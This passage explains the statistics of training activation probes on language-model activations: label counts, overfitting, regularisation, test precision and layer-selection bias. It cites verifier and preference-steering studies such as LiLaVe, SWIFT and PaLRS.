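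In one test, LiLaVe's verifiers did better when trained on more answers per question. Piotrowski and colleagues trained some verifiers on one greedy answer per question and others on eight answers sampled at a temperature of 0.2. On new greedy answers, the eightfold increase raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.779 on GSM8K, from 0.934 to 0.944 on linear equations and from 0.846 to 0.850 on MATH. Answers sampled at such a low temperature are often nearly identical, so more varied ones might have helped more.

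Having too few examples of the rarer label can also limit a probe. Gemma-2-2B solves only about 5% of MATH problems, so 5,000 of its answers would include about 250 correct ones. LiLaVe's AUC for this model on MATH was 0.53, little better than guessing, and Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the shortage of correct answers explains this.

### How a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail

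A probe with 4,096 weights w and a constant b can fit 400 labelled examples perfectly, whatever their labels are. Each example gives one equation, in which w·h + b for its activation h equals a target such as 1 or −1, and 400 equations in 4,097 unknowns have a solution unless some of the activations are redundant. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything.

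A simple model shows the effect on new examples. Suppose each of the d numbers in an activation has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the averages of the two classes lie at a distance of 1 on either side of zero. The best possible probe is then right 84% of the time. If a researcher instead estimates the direction from n examples by subtracting one class's average from the other's, the accuracies are approximately

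training: Φ(√(1 + d/n))

new examples: Φ(1/√(1 + d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Independent examples | Training accuracy, d = 4,096 | New examples, d = 4,096 | New examples, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 67% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 80% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Real probes often do better than the figures in the d = 4,096 column, because real activations vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions. The last column shows why discarding the other directions can help. Guo and colleagues kept only 50 directions in SWIFT's preliminary test for this reason, after a classifier on full activations had overfitted. Discarding directions helps only if the signal lies in those that remain.

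*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes other ways to fit fewer weights. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The probe is then fitted only to the entries that differ most between the classes. Another method fits no weights and checks whether an activation is closer in direction to the average positive or the average negative example.

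### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation discourages large weights, usually by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has no best solution when a probe can separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling all the weights and the constant always lowers the loss, so the optimiser keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. With the penalty, making a weight larger helps only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

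For a probe trained with squared error, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies the fitted weight along each main direction of variation by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation of the training activations along that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with s = 100 keeps 91% of its weight and one with s = 1 keeps 9%. This reduces the influence of tiny differences that happen to match the training labels. If λ is too large, the penalty also suppresses real signals, so researchers choose λ using held-out prompts.

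Early stopping has a similar effect. Training usually starts with small weights and fits patterns shared by many examples before it fits the peculiarities of single examples. Guo and colleagues stopped training SWIFT when the loss on the held-back fifth of the data had not improved for three passes, and kept the version with the lowest loss.

They also used a weight penalty, but it was too small to matter. Each update shrank the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty, 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹. One pass through 38,400 answers in batches of 16 takes 2,400 updates, so even 100 passes would shrink the weights by only 0.02%. Early stopping must therefore have provided nearly all the protection against overfitting. It works best if the held-back data come from different questions than the training data, because a probe that has memorised a question can also do well on other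 answers to it.

### How precise a test is

The test set needs enough prompts too. If a probe is right on a share p of n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 examples, 4 with 500 and 2 with 2,000. A score of 70% on 100 examples is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 61% to 79%.

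Related test sentences also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kortukov and colleagues tested each FPCG probe on 100 prompts, or about 40,000 sentences under the earlier assumption. If the sentences were independent, the margin of error at 70% accuracy would be under half a percentage point. With an effective sample size of 200, it is about 6 points, so accuracy may have exceeded 70% by chance in some of the 20 combinations where it did.

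Testing two probes on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If two similar probes disagree on 10% of 500 examples, that difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. If each probe were tested on a separate set of 500, the margin would be nearly 6 points.

### Picking the best of 32 layers

Suppose probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each one on 100 examples. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points, and the highest of 32 independent scores is on average 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring layer would score about 79%, although it is no better than the others. With 500 examples per probe, it would score about 74%.

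Scores from different layers are correlated, because the layers share much of their content and the researcher tests them on the same examples. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring layer's average advantage falls to about 4 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 500. These advantages are still as large as many of the differences between methods in this field.

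Noise can also hide a better layer. If one layer has a true accuracy of 75% and the other 31 have 70%, the better layer scores highest only about 18% of the time with 100 independent test examples per layer, and 64% with 500. The choice would be easier if the probes tended to make errors on the same examples, but a small dataset also makes it harder because each probe has less training data.

With few labels, it may be better to try fewer layers. Testing eight layers instead of 32 reduces the amount by which chance is expected to inflate the best layer's score, from 9.5 points to 6.5 on 100 independent examples. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that a researcher can skip the search and make an informed guess, choosing a layer between the middle of the model and two thirds of the way through. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. It divides the prompts into, say, five groups and tests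 each group with a probe fitted to the other four, but the best-scoring layer's result is still biased upward.

### What a few hundred preference labels can do

Galatolo and Beloucif used a preference probe to label data for fine-tuning, and varied the probe's training set from 10 to 1,000 labelled pairs. A judge model compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the model before preference training. Performance began to rise only after 100 pairs. The fine-tuned model won or tied about 77% of comparisons when the probe was trained on 250 pairs and 81% when it was trained on 500. The gain from 500 to 1,000 was small.

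With 500 test prompts, each of those rates has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so exactly where the curve flattens is uncertain. Counting ties also inflates the rates, because an unchanged model would tie every time. These results are for the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how many labels a probe would need to guide decoding.

With 500 labels, fine-tuning the language model as a classifier can work better than training a probe, depending on the dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif compared the two methods on Qwen3-0.6B, using the same training pairs for both. The probe labelled 57.7% of HH-RLHF pairs and 62.1% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 56.5% and 57.2% for the classifier. On Nectar, the classifier labelled 85.5% correctly and the probe 75.3%.

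La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, extract a preference direction from only 100 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Their method, PaLRS, uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a steering vector, so it changes activations rather than choosing among candidates.

All five models tested improved on GSM8K by 2 to 10 points with vectors from mathematical preferences. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72% to 82%. PaLRS also beat DPO trained on the same 100 pairs in every case and took about a tenth of the time, although 100 pairs is very little data for DPO.

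The five improvements are weaker evidence than they may seem, because La Cava and Tagarelli used a shortened benchmark with about 100 questions. They also ran a grid search, trying many combinations of data subset and steering strength, and reported the best configuration for each model. Trying several subsets uses more than 100 labelled pairs in total. If they chose the best configuration by its test score, that would exaggerate the gain, just as choosing the best of many layers would.

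### What more data cannot repair

More examples make a probe better at predicting its labels, which helps only if the labels measure the right thing. Random errors, like those in the noisy preference labels, mainly raise the number of labels needed. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a probe needs about 2.8 times as many. Adding labels doesn't correct systematic errors. ThoughtProbe's labels recorded whether an answer showed its steps, so more of them would have made the probe better at detecting visible steps, but not necessarily correct reasoning.

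More training data from one domain may not help a probe in another. When Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on 1,000 MATH questions and tested it on simple linear equations, its AUC was 0.53. Training it on 1,000 linear equations instead gave 0.93. A modest number of labels from the new domain would probably help more here than thousands of additional MATH problems.
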